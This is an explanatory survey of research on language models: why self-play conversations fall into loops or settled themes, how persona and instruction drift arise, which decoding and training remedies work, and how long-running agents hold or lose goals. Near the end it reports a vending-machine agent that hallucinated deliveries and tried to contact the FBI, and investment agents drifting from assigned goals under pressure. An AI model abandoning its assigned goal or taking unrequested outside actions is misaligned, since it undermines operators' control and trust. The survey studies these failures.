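In February 2026, a researcher in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, catalogued how conversations between two copies of the same model end. Each conversation ran for 30 turns and began with one of five openings, all of which told the models to discuss whatever they liked. Each model's conversations ended in roughly the same way across the five openings, but the endings differed between models.

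GPT-5.2 turned conversations into engineering. In one, the two copies produced version after version of a "Growth Contract" for career planning and kept asking each other for the details of a job that neither had. Grok 4.1 Fast escalated into strings of invented cosmic superlatives, which the researcher called word salad. Claude Opus 4.5 examined its own honesty, with one copy accusing the other of performing modesty. The two copies then said goodbye, exchanged several empty messages, and remarked that exchanging silence was also a loop.

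All five openings are similar and, as some readers complained, sound rather like an invitation to philosophise. One reader also questioned the Claude result after noticing that both copies of Claude seemed to treat the exchange as one between two AI systems from the start. The researcher said every model got only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, but the reader suspected that Claude had received a different system prompt, which would have made self-examination a natural subject.

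The researcher also asked GPT-5.2 to talk about climbing. The conversation began normally, but the two copies of the model then started drafting scripts to explain why grades differ between gyms, and ended up repeating the same short line about grades. The subject came from the opening, while the habit of drafting scripts came from the model. A different opening would have led to a different repeated line, as expected with a verbatim loop.

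Changing the role made little difference to Grok. When one of two Grok copies played a bored office worker who wanted help with a spreadsheet, they soon moved on to fantasy football, video games and beer, mostly in capital letters. Two copies of Claude in the same set-up wound the conversation down with increasingly tender goodbyes.

Forbidding the habits didn't remove them either. The researcher gave GPT-5.2 nine rules, including bans on protocols, version numbers, code and decision trees, and told it to talk like a person. The conversation started with the topic of feeling busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22, one copy was offering a menu of options for choosing a ten-minute task, and the final message was a set of rules for drafting a paragraph. This suggests a strong tendency in the model. However, it is a single example, and the rules put words such as "protocols" and "decision trees" into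 the context.

With both the nine rules and the climbing topic, GPT-5.2 stayed on climbing in all three runs and kept adding detail. The researcher saw its usual engineering style in how it analysed the start of a fall. One reader showed the discussions to a friend who knows climbing, and the friend thought they sounded like people who had read a lot about it but never tried it.

### One model at several stages of training

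Comparing GPT-5.2 with Claude can't show which part of a model's training matters, because the two differ in almost every way. OLMo is more useful because its developers publish versions saved during training. The researcher ran the same experiment on several of these versions, most of which have 32 billion parameters.

| Stage of post-training | How the conversations ended |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on example answers, step 1,000 | Repeated lists of policies, with a growing chain of postscripts |
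| Supervised fine-tuning, step 6,000 | The same paragraphs going back and forth word for word, in all five conversations |
| Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers | Varied content, such as programming tutorials and a fantasy story with an advancing plot |
| Early reinforcement learning | The richest content, including physics and gene editing |
| Reinforcement learning, step 2,300 | Calm, near-empty lines about listening and waiting, in four of five conversations |

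Here the openings stayed the same and the endings changed with the training. The endings also moved from one level of convergence to another, from repeated strings to a repeated mood. This is the closest link anyone has found between verbatim loops and settled themes. (It isn't quite a single sequence, because the versions come from two branches of OLMo, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason.)

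The researcher suspects that a long conversation between copies of the assistant is so unlike the training data that the assistant reverts to the behavior of its base model. This fits the repetitive early versions well but the calm endings poorly, because those became common late in reinforcement learning, when the model had moved furthest from its base.

The word-for-word cycles may have a simpler cause than self-reinforcement. Each copy wrote a paragraph offering help and asking what the other wanted to do. The other copy had no request to make, so the most natural reply from a helpful assistant was the same offer. An exchange like this can repeat forever even if the model sees only the latest message. Wang and colleagues' paraphrases alternated in this way, without any memory of earlier rounds. Giving each copy only the latest message would test whether the loops need the accumulated history.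 If the loops continued, self-reinforcement would not be needed to explain them.

One reader measured repetition by compressing the transcripts. A compression program stores repeated passages only once, so the original size divided by the compressed size is higher for repetitive text. The results broadly agree with the descriptions:

| Transcripts | Compression ratio |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 to 12 |
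| Grok 4.1 Fast | 12 to 15 |
| OLMo 3 32B during supervised fine-tuning | 17 to 54 |
| OLMo 3 32B after preference training | 16 |
| OLMo 3 32B, released reasoning model | 17 |
| Trinity Large | 57 |

The compression ratio is a crude measure of repetition. Ordinary English prose usually compresses only three- or fourfold, so a ratio of 11 for conversations full of new content suggests that the files contain some text more than once. Conversations between two different models had ratios between 3 and 4, which may be because mixed pairs repeat themselves less, but their files may also have been laid out differently. Four files from the same OLMo version, at step 1,000, had ratios from 17 to 54. Each file has only five conversations, so a few loops can change its ratio a great deal.

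Samples this small also can't show whether a theme becomes more common as conversations get longer, which would distinguish an absorbing state from a character fixed at the start.

### Endings that depend on the opening

The opening matters more when it introduces a strong character or an unusual subject. In *Mapping LLM attractor states*, Bricknell (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3 the 1,000 longest conversations in a public collection of chats between people and language models. After each one, the model was asked which part of the conversation felt most alive. The answers formed five clusters under each of four clustering methods.

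About a fifth of the conversations were close to pornographic, and they produced a cluster of sensual, bodily answers. To see how well the conversation predicts the cluster, Bricknell trained a simple classifier on half of the conversations and tested it on the other half. Its average kappa was 0.505. Kappa measures how often predictions are right beyond what chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

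If chance gave 25% agreement, a kappa of 0.505 would mean the classifier was right about 63% of the time. The answer can therefore often be predicted from the topic of the conversation before it. The model matters too, since DeepSeek-V3 had a sensual cluster and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Bricknell suggests this is because DeepSeek-V3 has weaker restrictions on explicit content.

Bricknell describes attractors as patterns that resist disturbance up to a point, and set out to see how stable they were. But the experiment included no disturbance, so it can't show whether the clusters resist one. The model gave one answer to one rather leading question, after reading a conversation that mostly came from elsewhere, instead of talking to itself for many turns. One reader suggested repeating the experiment with a neutral question, because the clusters might disappear. Bricknell found a set of reactions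 to different openings, but it is still unknown whether any of them would last.

Some informal observations of GPT-4o are better evidence that one model can have several end states. After reading the MATS catalogue, one person ran about 30 self-play conversations with open-ended prompts, and most ended in bullet points about technology or AI. Another reader started a conversation with a "spiral persona", a mystical character that GPT-4o sometimes adopts in long chats with users. It ended in ceremonial prose about stillness and sanctuary, and the reader said such conversations reliably end this way. An opening that establishes a character can therefore determine which ending the model reaches, as we would expect if the context works as evidence about who is speaking.

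### Which endings are loops?

An ending is a loop rather than a theme when much of the wording repeats. Ko and Geiping measured the overlap between consecutive turns with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words two texts share in the same order, where 1 means the texts are identical. In the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, the score rose and levelled off at about 0.67 to 0.85. In Grok and Claude, it rose only from about 0.13 to 0.2. Vocabulary became less varied over time in all the models.

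| Ending | Wording | What recurs |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo late in supervised fine-tuning, free conversation | Word for word | Offers of help |
| GPT-5.2 on climbing | Word for word | A line about climbing grades |
| GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite in debates | Mostly reused | Mutual praise and agreement |
| Nemotron in debates | Mostly reused, with some slogans word for word | Emphatic certainty |
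| GPT-4.1 nano on phones in schools | Near-identical paraphrases | A template about responsible citizens |
| GPT-5.2 with an open prompt | Mostly new | Designing systems |
| Claude Haiku and Grok in debates | Mostly new | Comments on the conversation (Claude); rebuttals (Grok) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with an open prompt | New at first, then almost nothing | Self-examination and farewells |

The first two rows show verbatim loops, and the next three show near-verbatim ones. Only the GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok conversations kept a theme or manner while producing new content, and even the Claude Opus 4.5 conversations eventually ran out of new things to say.

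A recurring ending is therefore weaker evidence against a loop than it seems. OLMo's conversations were verbatim loops, yet they ended in the same offers of help from all five openings. Training can make one sentence so likely that a model eventually produces it from almost any opening and then loops on it. Claude Haiku's comments on the conversation differ because they recurred in new words across unrelated topics. Starting the fine-tuned OLMo on 20 specific topics would show whether its conversations still end in offers of help or loop on a sentence specific to each topic.

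## What breaks a loop, and what restores a drifting persona?

Trying to stop loops and settled personas is another way to test whether they have the same cause. If they do, whatever breaks a loop should also weaken a settled persona. But a remedy that works on both wouldn't prove that they share a cause, because one remedy can fix unrelated problems, just as restarting a computer clears many different faults.

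### Randomness and nucleus sampling

The best-known early remedy is nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed in 2019. At each step, the program keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens that reaches a threshold, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

P′(x) = P(x) / (total probability of the set) if x is in the set, and 0 otherwise

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.05. With a threshold of 0.9, the program keeps the three and raises their probabilities to 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. An older method, top-k sampling, keeps the same number of tokens however probable they are, so it includes bad candidates when only one token makes sense and excludes good ones when hundreds do.

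Random sampling breaks the loops, and cutting off the least likely tokens keeps the text coherent. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence of text sampled from the full distribution to tens of thousands of improbable tokens that, taken together, are picked too often.

Loops became a problem again with reasoning models. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that chat models by then largely avoided loops even under greedy decoding. But for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two open reasoning models from early 2025, the general recommendation was a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7. Pipis and colleagues, who consider raising the temperature a stopgap, likewise found that most providers advised against low temperatures.

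### Penalties on repeated tokens

*CTRL*, a paper from the same year as nucleus sampling, tried to avoid loops without randomness. *CTRL* (2019) introduced the repetition penalty, which divides the logit, or raw score, of every token that has already appeared by a number θ, usually about 1.2. Suppose greedy decoding has to choose between a token that would continue a loop, with a logit of 12, and a single rival with a logit of 10.5:

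| Situation | Logit of repeated token | Logit of rival | Probability of repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12 | 10.5 | 0.82 |
| Penalty, rival is new | 10 | 10.5 | 0.38 |
| Penalty, rival has also appeared before | 10 | 8.75 | 0.78 |
| Penalty, rival is new, but the loop has raised the first logit to 14 | 11.67 | 10.5 | 0.76 |

The penalty breaks the loop only in the second row. In the third row, it divides both logits by the same number, which is equivalent to raising the temperature to 1.2 and doesn't change which token greedy decoding picks. Long reasoning traces mostly resemble the third row because nearly every common token has already appeared. In the last row, self-reinforcement has become too strong for the penalty to overcome, since the penalty stays the same however often a token recurs.

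The frequency penalty does grow, because it subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for every earlier occurrence. With an amount of 0.3, a token that has occurred 10 times loses 3, and a full stop that has occurred 200 times loses 60. In long texts, the penalty therefore bans tokens that any text needs. When Ginart and colleagues used this setting on QwQ-32B with greedy decoding, the model repeated one token until the penalty became too large, then switched to another and repeated that.

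They tested both penalties on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using science and mathematics questions. The frequency penalty failed badly even at low values. The repetition penalty worked better, but up to about 4% of responses still looped at low temperatures.

Their own method, the LZ penalty, is named after the Lempel-Ziv family of compression programs. It looks for earlier copies of the most recent text within a 512-token window and favours next tokens that would make the text harder to compress. It reduced loops to practically zero, even under greedy decoding, without lowering the models' scores on the questions.

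This penalty is quite small. At the strength Ginart and colleagues used, it raises a token that doesn't occur in the window by at most about 2.7 logits relative to one that continues a repeated passage, which multiplies its odds against that token by about 15. This can overturn a probability of 0.9 for the repeated token, where the odds are 9 to 1, but not 0.999. Under greedy decoding, the penalty can therefore only stop a loop early, before the repeated token's probability gets too high. The penalty still worked very well, which is good evidence that loops are much easier to prevent than to break.

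Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, had earlier modified the repetition penalty for GPT2-XL, an older base model. They penalized only tokens that had appeared among the latest 100. Strong penalties tend to make a model end its text early, so they also made early endings harder. To measure self-reinforcement, they calculated the share of four-token sequences in a text that became more probable when they recurred. This share was 37.8% under greedy decoding, 1.7% under nucleus sampling and 0.8% with their method.

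These figures don't show that the tendency to reinforce repeats is gone. A text that hardly repeats anything will score near zero even if the model strongly reinforces the few repeats it produces. Zhu and colleagues also found that, with their method, the model still put more probability on its top candidates than it did under ordinary sampling.

### Training models not to repeat

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, changed the model instead of the decoding method. Ordinary training rewards a model for giving the correct next token a high probability. Unlikelihood training adds a loss for giving unwanted tokens a high probability:

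−(sum of log(1 − p(c)) over all unwanted tokens c)

An unwanted token with a probability of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.1 adds only 0.1. In the first stage of training, the unwanted tokens were all those already in the text, except the correct next one. In the second stage, the model wrote continuations of 100 tokens, and the loss applied to tokens in repeated sequences.

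Under greedy decoding, the first stage of training reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 28.3%. The second stage, which trained the model on its own mistakes, reduced it to 5.8% in just 1,500 updates.

The model's tendency to predict words from the recent text fell much less. Before unlikelihood training, its most probable next word had already appeared in the recent text 62.7% of the time, compared with 48.7% for the words people wrote. Afterwards it was 55.9%, so about half of the excess remained, although most of the repeated sequences had disappeared. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' later finding that unlikelihood training leaves self-reinforcement largely in place.

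More recent work on reasoning models changes how they reason. *SEER* (2025) fine-tunes them to write shorter chains of thought, mainly to save computation, but this also reduced the number of loops on all four sets of programming tasks:

| Task set | Loops before | Loops after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect-Detection | 222 | 7 | 96.8% |
| Code-Search | 15 | 1 | 93.3% |
| MathQA-Python | 85 | 23 | 72.9% |
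| APPS | 2,755 | 1,711 | 37.9% |

The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each set, so it is unclear how well the benefit carries over to other tasks. The results also don't show whether loops became rarer because shorter reasoning contains fewer backward steps that could start one, or because it leaves less time for one to start. APPS had by far the most loops and the smallest reduction, so training for brevity is at best a partial fix.

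### Why a theme survives a token penalty

One of Welleck and colleagues' examples shows that an idea can keep repeating even when its wording repeats less. The original model continued a passage about a basketball player with a series of sentences in which he was named to the Atlantic 10 first team on one date after another. After unlikelihood training, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the example fell from 28% to 6%, but the new text still had him receiving honours, though different ones, on successive dates.

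A calculation shows why penalties have this weakness. Suppose a conversation has settled on cosmic unity, and the next important word will be "unity", "oneness", "wholeness" or "union", each with a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.2 belongs to words that would change the subject. If "unity" has just appeared and a penalty cuts its odds to a quarter, the probability of staying on the theme falls only from 80% to 76%. If all four words have appeared, it falls to 50%. But in a long conversation the words for other subjects have probably appeared too. If so, the penalty also applies to them, and the probability of staying on the theme returns to 80%.

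A penalty also leaves the context unchanged, so the earlier talk of unity still makes more of it likely. If the penalty covers only a limited window, as in Zhu and colleagues' method, a word can return once its last use is more than 100 tokens back. Banning a habit by instruction may not be enough either, since GPT-5.2 ended up drafting rules again after a prompt had forbidden its usual engineering style.

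Reasoning loops have the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Circular Reasoning*, the models' reasoning was already repeating before their text did, so a penalty on repeated words would come too late to prevent the loop.

This weakness makes token penalties poor evidence about causes. Even if themes grow through the same kind of feedback as loops, but acting on meaning, a penalty on repeated words would fail to stop them. A fairer comparison would penalise repeated meaning, for example by generating several candidate replies at each turn and choosing the one whose embedding is least similar to the earlier replies. If the theme still kept returning, feedback between turns would be a less likely explanation, and a strong tendency in the model itself a more likely one.

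### When the system prompt loses its hold

A persona can also change without any reinforcement if the instruction that set it loses influence. Li, Liu and colleagues proposed this explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), after testing models that are now several generations old. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, the instruction placed before a conversation. One prompt might require every reply in French, and the other might tell the model to be very happy.

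After eight rounds, the researchers went back to each round and replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A program checked whether the answer was in French. Averaged over 200 pairs of prompts, the tested model followed its own instruction less and less as the conversation went on. It also gradually started to follow its partner's instruction, which it had never seen.

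Li, Liu and colleagues suspected that the model's attention to its system prompt was weakening. They measured this attention in the smaller Llama 2 7B and found that, in the attention head they show, it stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between one reply and the next. Under the simplest explanation, dilution, attention would instead fall steadily as the text grew, because a 100-token prompt makes up a tenth of a 1,000-token conversation but only a fortieth of a 4,000-token one.

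They explain this with a simplified mathematical model. A language model's own text stays close to its system prompt in the internal representation, so it takes little attention away from the prompt. The other speaker's text adds new material, which does take attention away. In this account, the language model's own words don't cause the drift, whereas self-reinforcement would predict that they do.

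Fading attention explains why a model leaves its assigned persona, but not which persona it adopts next. If the tested model had only lost track of its instruction to speak French, it should have gone back to being an ordinary assistant, but it took on its partner's manner. The tested model could only have learned that manner from the partner's messages, so copying or inference about the speaker must also be involved. Fading attention also cannot explain the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4, because those began with hardly any instructions to forget.

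To counteract the drift, Li, Liu and colleagues forced the model to pay more attention to its system prompt. If the prompt receives a share π of the attention, their method, split-softmax, raises this to πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest to make room. With k = 0.5, a share of 0.1 becomes 0.32. They compared this with two other methods:

- Prompt repetition inserts the system prompt again before some or all of the user's messages.
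- Classifier-free guidance runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

Guidance, split-softmax and prompt repetition all lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test when applied strongly, so the researchers compared them at settings that caused a similar drop in score. Guidance worked very well in the first round but poorly in long conversations. Split-softmax worked better than prompt repetition in the early rounds but worse in the later ones.

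This only weakly supports fading attention as the cause. More attention to the instruction would probably help no matter what had weakened its effect, just as holding a model near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis works regardless of what moved it away. Prompt repetition is even less useful for identifying the cause, because it gives the model a recent copy of the instruction to attend to, but also more text to copy from and more evidence about who is speaking.

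### Does drift settle down?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, asked whether drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They used GPT-4.1 as a model of staying on task and measured how far other models' next-token distributions were from its own. If q is the tested model's distribution and p is GPT-4.1's, the divergence is

D = sum of q · ln(q/p) over all tokens

D is 0 when the distributions are identical, and large when the tested model favours tokens that are improbable for GPT-4.1.

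In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while the user asked for more and more informality over eight turns. In another, the model played a customer with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard or booking a flight. D went up and down but didn't keep rising in either task. To describe this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next:

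Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b · Dₜ

They interpret a negative b as a restoring force that pulls the model back towards the equilibrium D* = −a/b, where the average change is zero.

The data aren't evidence for such a force. If each turn's D were a random draw around a fixed average, independent of the turn before, an unusually high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and the fitted b would be about −1. For Llama 3.1 70B, b was −1.05. The result is still evidence against runaway growth, at least over conversations this short.

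Some of the other fits make little sense as equilibria. The line can also be written as Dₜ₊₁ = a + (1 + b) · Dₜ, where 1 + b is the gain from one turn to the next. With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a b of −2.44 and therefore a gain of −1.44, so any departure from the supposed equilibrium would change direction and grow by 44% every turn. Each fit seems to rest on only the seven changes between eight turns, which may be why the values are so erratic.

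Dongre and colleagues also restated the goal at turns 4 and 7 of the customer conversations. Another model, o1, scored how well each reply fitted the customer's goal and character, from 1 to 5. These are averages over all turns:

| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Score without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
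| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

The divergence fell by 6% to 12%, and the scores rose by 16% to 27%. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so the effect after it was presumably larger. The divergence may have changed less because it also includes differences in style between each model and GPT-4.1, which no reminder would remove.

The reminders were less reliable in the rewriting task. The estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model. The paper nevertheless describes a consistent downward shift.

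Researchers could help separate the explanations by giving the same reminder after two conversations of equal length, one in which the model followed its instruction throughout and one in which it drifted. If the instruction had only lost attention, the reminder should work equally well in both. If the drifted replies now serve as examples to copy or as evidence about the speaker, the reminder should work less well in the conversation that drifted.

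### What each remedy has achieved

Researchers have mostly tested remedies for loops on loops and remedies for drift on drift:

| Remedy | Effect on verbatim loops | Effect on themes or personas |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | GPT-2 Large: stuck passages fell from 73.66% under greedy decoding to 0.22% under full sampling | Paraphrases kept alternating at higher temperatures; no measurement found for personas |
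| Token penalty | Reasoning models: up to about 4% of responses still looped with the repetition penalty, practically none with the LZ penalty | No measurement found |
| Reminder | No measurement found | Scores for staying in role rose by 16–27% |
| New outside input | No measurement found | After a 400-token insertion, about 36% of runs in Kaplanski's experiment left their cluster of text and were still outside it at the end |
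| Reset of the context | On one problem, QwQ-32B escaped when it continued from before a student model's final loop, but not from inside it | No measurement found |

The row on randomness comes closest to a direct comparison. Sampling nearly eliminated verbatim loops in GPT-2 Large, but the paraphrase cycles survived it. The characteristic endings in Ko and Geiping's debates also survived when they reran some of the debates with new random seeds. These results would be expected if a single unlikely token can break a repeated sentence, while a theme can continue after almost any choice of words. They don't rule out a common feedback, because feedback on meaning would also survive small changes in wording.

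Resetting the context would be more informative. Agent developers already do this partially when they trim old material from long contexts. In a conversation that has settled on a persona, one could replace the earlier turns with a single sentence describing the speaker. The persona should weaken if it depends on many repeated examples, but the sentence might be enough to sustain it if the model only needs a description of the speaker.

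## Are an agent's goals held in place by repetition?

An agent that works on a task for hours may repeat the same command, keep making mistakes, or stick to one goal while changing its methods. Only the repeated command looks much like a verbatim loop.

### The blocked-action test

A simple way to tell a loop from a goal is to block the agent's usual action. Suppose an agent has ordered crisps from the same supplier every week, and the supplier closes. An agent in a loop sends the same order again, while an agent with the goal of keeping the shelves full looks for another supplier. If the agent does something new that doesn't help fill the shelves, it may have lost or replaced the goal.

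The result needs a baseline, because resending a blocked order can be sensible. Suppose 70% of agents with a long history repeat the order, and 40% of agents with the same goal but no history also repeat it. The history then accounts for only 30 of the 70 percentage points.

| What persists | What may change | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An action | Nothing | Block the action and see whether the agent repeats it |
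| A tendency to make errors | The particular errors | Correct the earlier errors and see whether accuracy recovers |
| A goal | The actions | Block the usual action and see whether the agent finds another way to the same end |

An agent that passes the blocked-action test has a goal, but the test doesn't show what keeps the goal in place. The agent might look for a new supplier only because its context mentions full shelves 200 times. Checking this would also require removing most of those mentions.

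### Repeated actions

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, describes an agent that completed the video game Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built the agent around Gemini 2.5 Pro. When its context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans.

The copying account predicts this, since a longer history contains more to copy. But the report calls the observation anecdotal and gives no counts. Long contexts also make information harder to use. On one test of finding items in long texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 58.0% with up to 128,000 tokens and 16.4% with a million. The agent may have repeated old actions because it could no longer use the rest of its context well.

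The same agent also went through something close to a blocked-action test. On the game's Cycling Road, a slope pushes the player south, and the agent got stuck on a spot where the only way out was north. Zhang's program sent button presses too slowly to climb. The agent kept the same goal and tried other ways out. Walking, an escape rope and a digging move all failed, and it didn't get out until four hours later, when it used Fly, a move for travelling between towns.

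A goal can persist even when it is impossible. In Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard lets the player pass in exchange for a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, he wants tea, which doesn't exist in the original game. The agent spent many hours looking for tea or trying to give it to the guard.

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day, and had to order products by email, restock the machine and set prices. It could keep notes but saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, but in at least one run it sold nothing. On average, every model stopped making sales before its run ended. (These models are several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to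 how often current agents fail.)

In Sonnet's most profitable run, it checked its balance and wrote up the day's results every day, and kept to one strategy throughout, so repeating actions was not itself the problem. In its shortest run, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so it couldn't restock the machine. It searched for a support team that didn't exist, wrote to imaginary executives about the coming collapse, and announced that the business had closed. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI. Sonnet held on to its false belief about the delivery, but its actions kept changing and no longer served the goal of making money, so the failure was not a loop of actions.

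Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between these breakdowns and when the context window filled up. A growing history can't explain them either, because the agent never saw more than 30,000 tokens of it.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) describes such a "meltdown" as a change from coherent but incorrect behaviour to incoherent looping and self-contradiction. It detects meltdowns by measuring the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls. But this measure can't show whether a routine is useful, as Sonnet's best run illustrates.

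### Repeated errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied models' errors on a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary in which each five-letter English word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

Nearly all the models got the first step right, but they didn't stay accurate for long. If a model's accuracy per step is a constant p, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without an error, which is 69 steps for p = 0.99. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, fell below a 50% chance within 15 steps. Accuracy per turn also declined as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous total, even if that total was wrong,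 so one early mistake did not automatically make later turns count as errors.

To find out why accuracy declined, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied the share that was wrong. Even with no errors in the history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. The harm was smaller in larger models, and those with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors rose, and this self-conditioning affected even the largest models.

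Verbatim copying can't easily explain this, because every turn has a new word and usually a new total. The model repeats the tendency to make errors rather than a particular wrong answer. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. This is close to the idea that a context works as evidence about who is speaking. A simpler possibility is that wrong answers are bad worked examples, from which the model learns that the total needn't match the dictionary.

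Even with self-conditioning, the error rate should level off unless earlier errors have a very strong influence on later ones. The same should be true of a theme that grows from turn to turn.

The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons: reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for success rather than a likely continuation, and the program deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. The written reasoning also didn't refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models that were told to reason step by step still self-conditioned.

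Gemma 3 12B also kept going for longer when its context contained only the most recent turns, and it did better with fewer of them. This works because the latest total contains all the information required from earlier turns. In an agent's work, the latest turn rarely does.

Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures of agents on more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping). These are loose upper estimates because they searched for agents that repeated mistakes, and an agent can also repeat a mistake because of a persistent gap in its knowledge, as happens in some reasoning loops.

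### Losing count

An agent can also fail because it loses track of a value it has to carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated this failure from others in a 400-step bookkeeping task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to recognise whether it had seen a record before, process the record, and add one to a counter. Serval scored these three parts separately and ran the task 20 times on each of two computers.

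Without any added text, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either computer, and processing errors stayed rare. But the model got worse at recognising duplicates. On one computer, the chance of a first duplicate-recognition error rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half to 0.011 in the second. Part of the increase came from records last seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and part from new records that the model wrongly reported as duplicates. The rate also rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning probably isn't the whole explanation. However, this restriction left just five errors after step 200 on each computer.

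A block of irrelevant text before each record made the counter fail in all 20 runs, with little effect on processing. Serval then tried to repair the counter in shorter runs of 200 steps:

| Text before each record | Runs in which the counter failed |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant block | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant block and the exact count so far | 0 of 20 |

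A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that needed one, eight then stayed correct for at least five steps, but four of those eight later failed again.

In another experiment, Serval added 10 to one counter in the model's history after at least 100 steps. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs, although the context held about 100 correct ones, so one recent line had more influence than a long series of earlier lines. This differs from self-conditioning because the model was still adding one correctly, as the task required, but from a wrong starting point. A mistaken entry in an agent's notes could persist in the same way without the agent ever repeating the mistake.

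### Drift away from an assigned goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep a goal when the situation pushes them towards another. The agents managed a simulated investment fund and were told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. No stock served both goals. To measure drift, the researchers compared the share of available money that an agent put into the right stocks with the share in an undisturbed run. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a drift score of 0.2.

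In one setting, agents received news and emails with arguments for the other goal. When the goal was profit and the instruction only stated it, drift scores for the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger instruction to ignore the other goal completely nearly eliminated the drift.

A change of goal was harder. The researchers told agents to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion and then switch to minimising emissions. The profit phase lasted up to 64 steps. All the models drifted more after longer profit phases, but to very different degrees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, whereas GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. The agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones of the wrong kind.

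One explanation is that the agent matches the pattern of its earlier actions. Another is that it adopts profit as its new goal. Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways to find the cause:

| What the agent saw after the profit phase | Result |
|---|---|
| One long message that repeated a single token | Much less drift in nearly all cases |
| The usual user messages, with nonsense in place of the agent's replies and tool results | More drift as the number of nonsense replies grew |
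| No history, but the same portfolio | No significant rise in drift after longer phases |
| A history written by another model | GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history, and Sonnet drifted slightly after GPT-4o mini's |

The run with no history rules out the state of the portfolio as the cause, and the single-token message rules out length alone. But neither condition distinguishes copying from inferring a new goal, because an agent could need its history for either.

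The nonsense replies come closest to doing so, because they contain no pursuit of profit from which to infer a goal. They still disrupted the agents, so a pattern in the context can interfere with an assigned goal without supplying another. The scoring weakens this control, because an agent that copies nonsense and never calls a trading tool gets the maximum drift score even though it isn't pursuing profit. Models that drifted more in the original experiment generally also drifted more here, but each correlation rests on five data points, and most were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

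The agents' purchases are also evidence against a complete change of goal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought almost entirely the right stocks after the switch but kept many of the old ones, so it did not pursue profit consistently. The assigned goal seems to have changed what it bought, but it continued its routine of buying without selling.

Pattern-matching is therefore the better explanation when agents only have to switch goals. It is less clearly the better one when agents also receive news and emails with arguments for profit. At the end of such runs, GPT-4o mini usually said its goal was partly or entirely profit. An agent may echo its context when asked about its goal, but we would also expect these answers if it had adopted a new goal.

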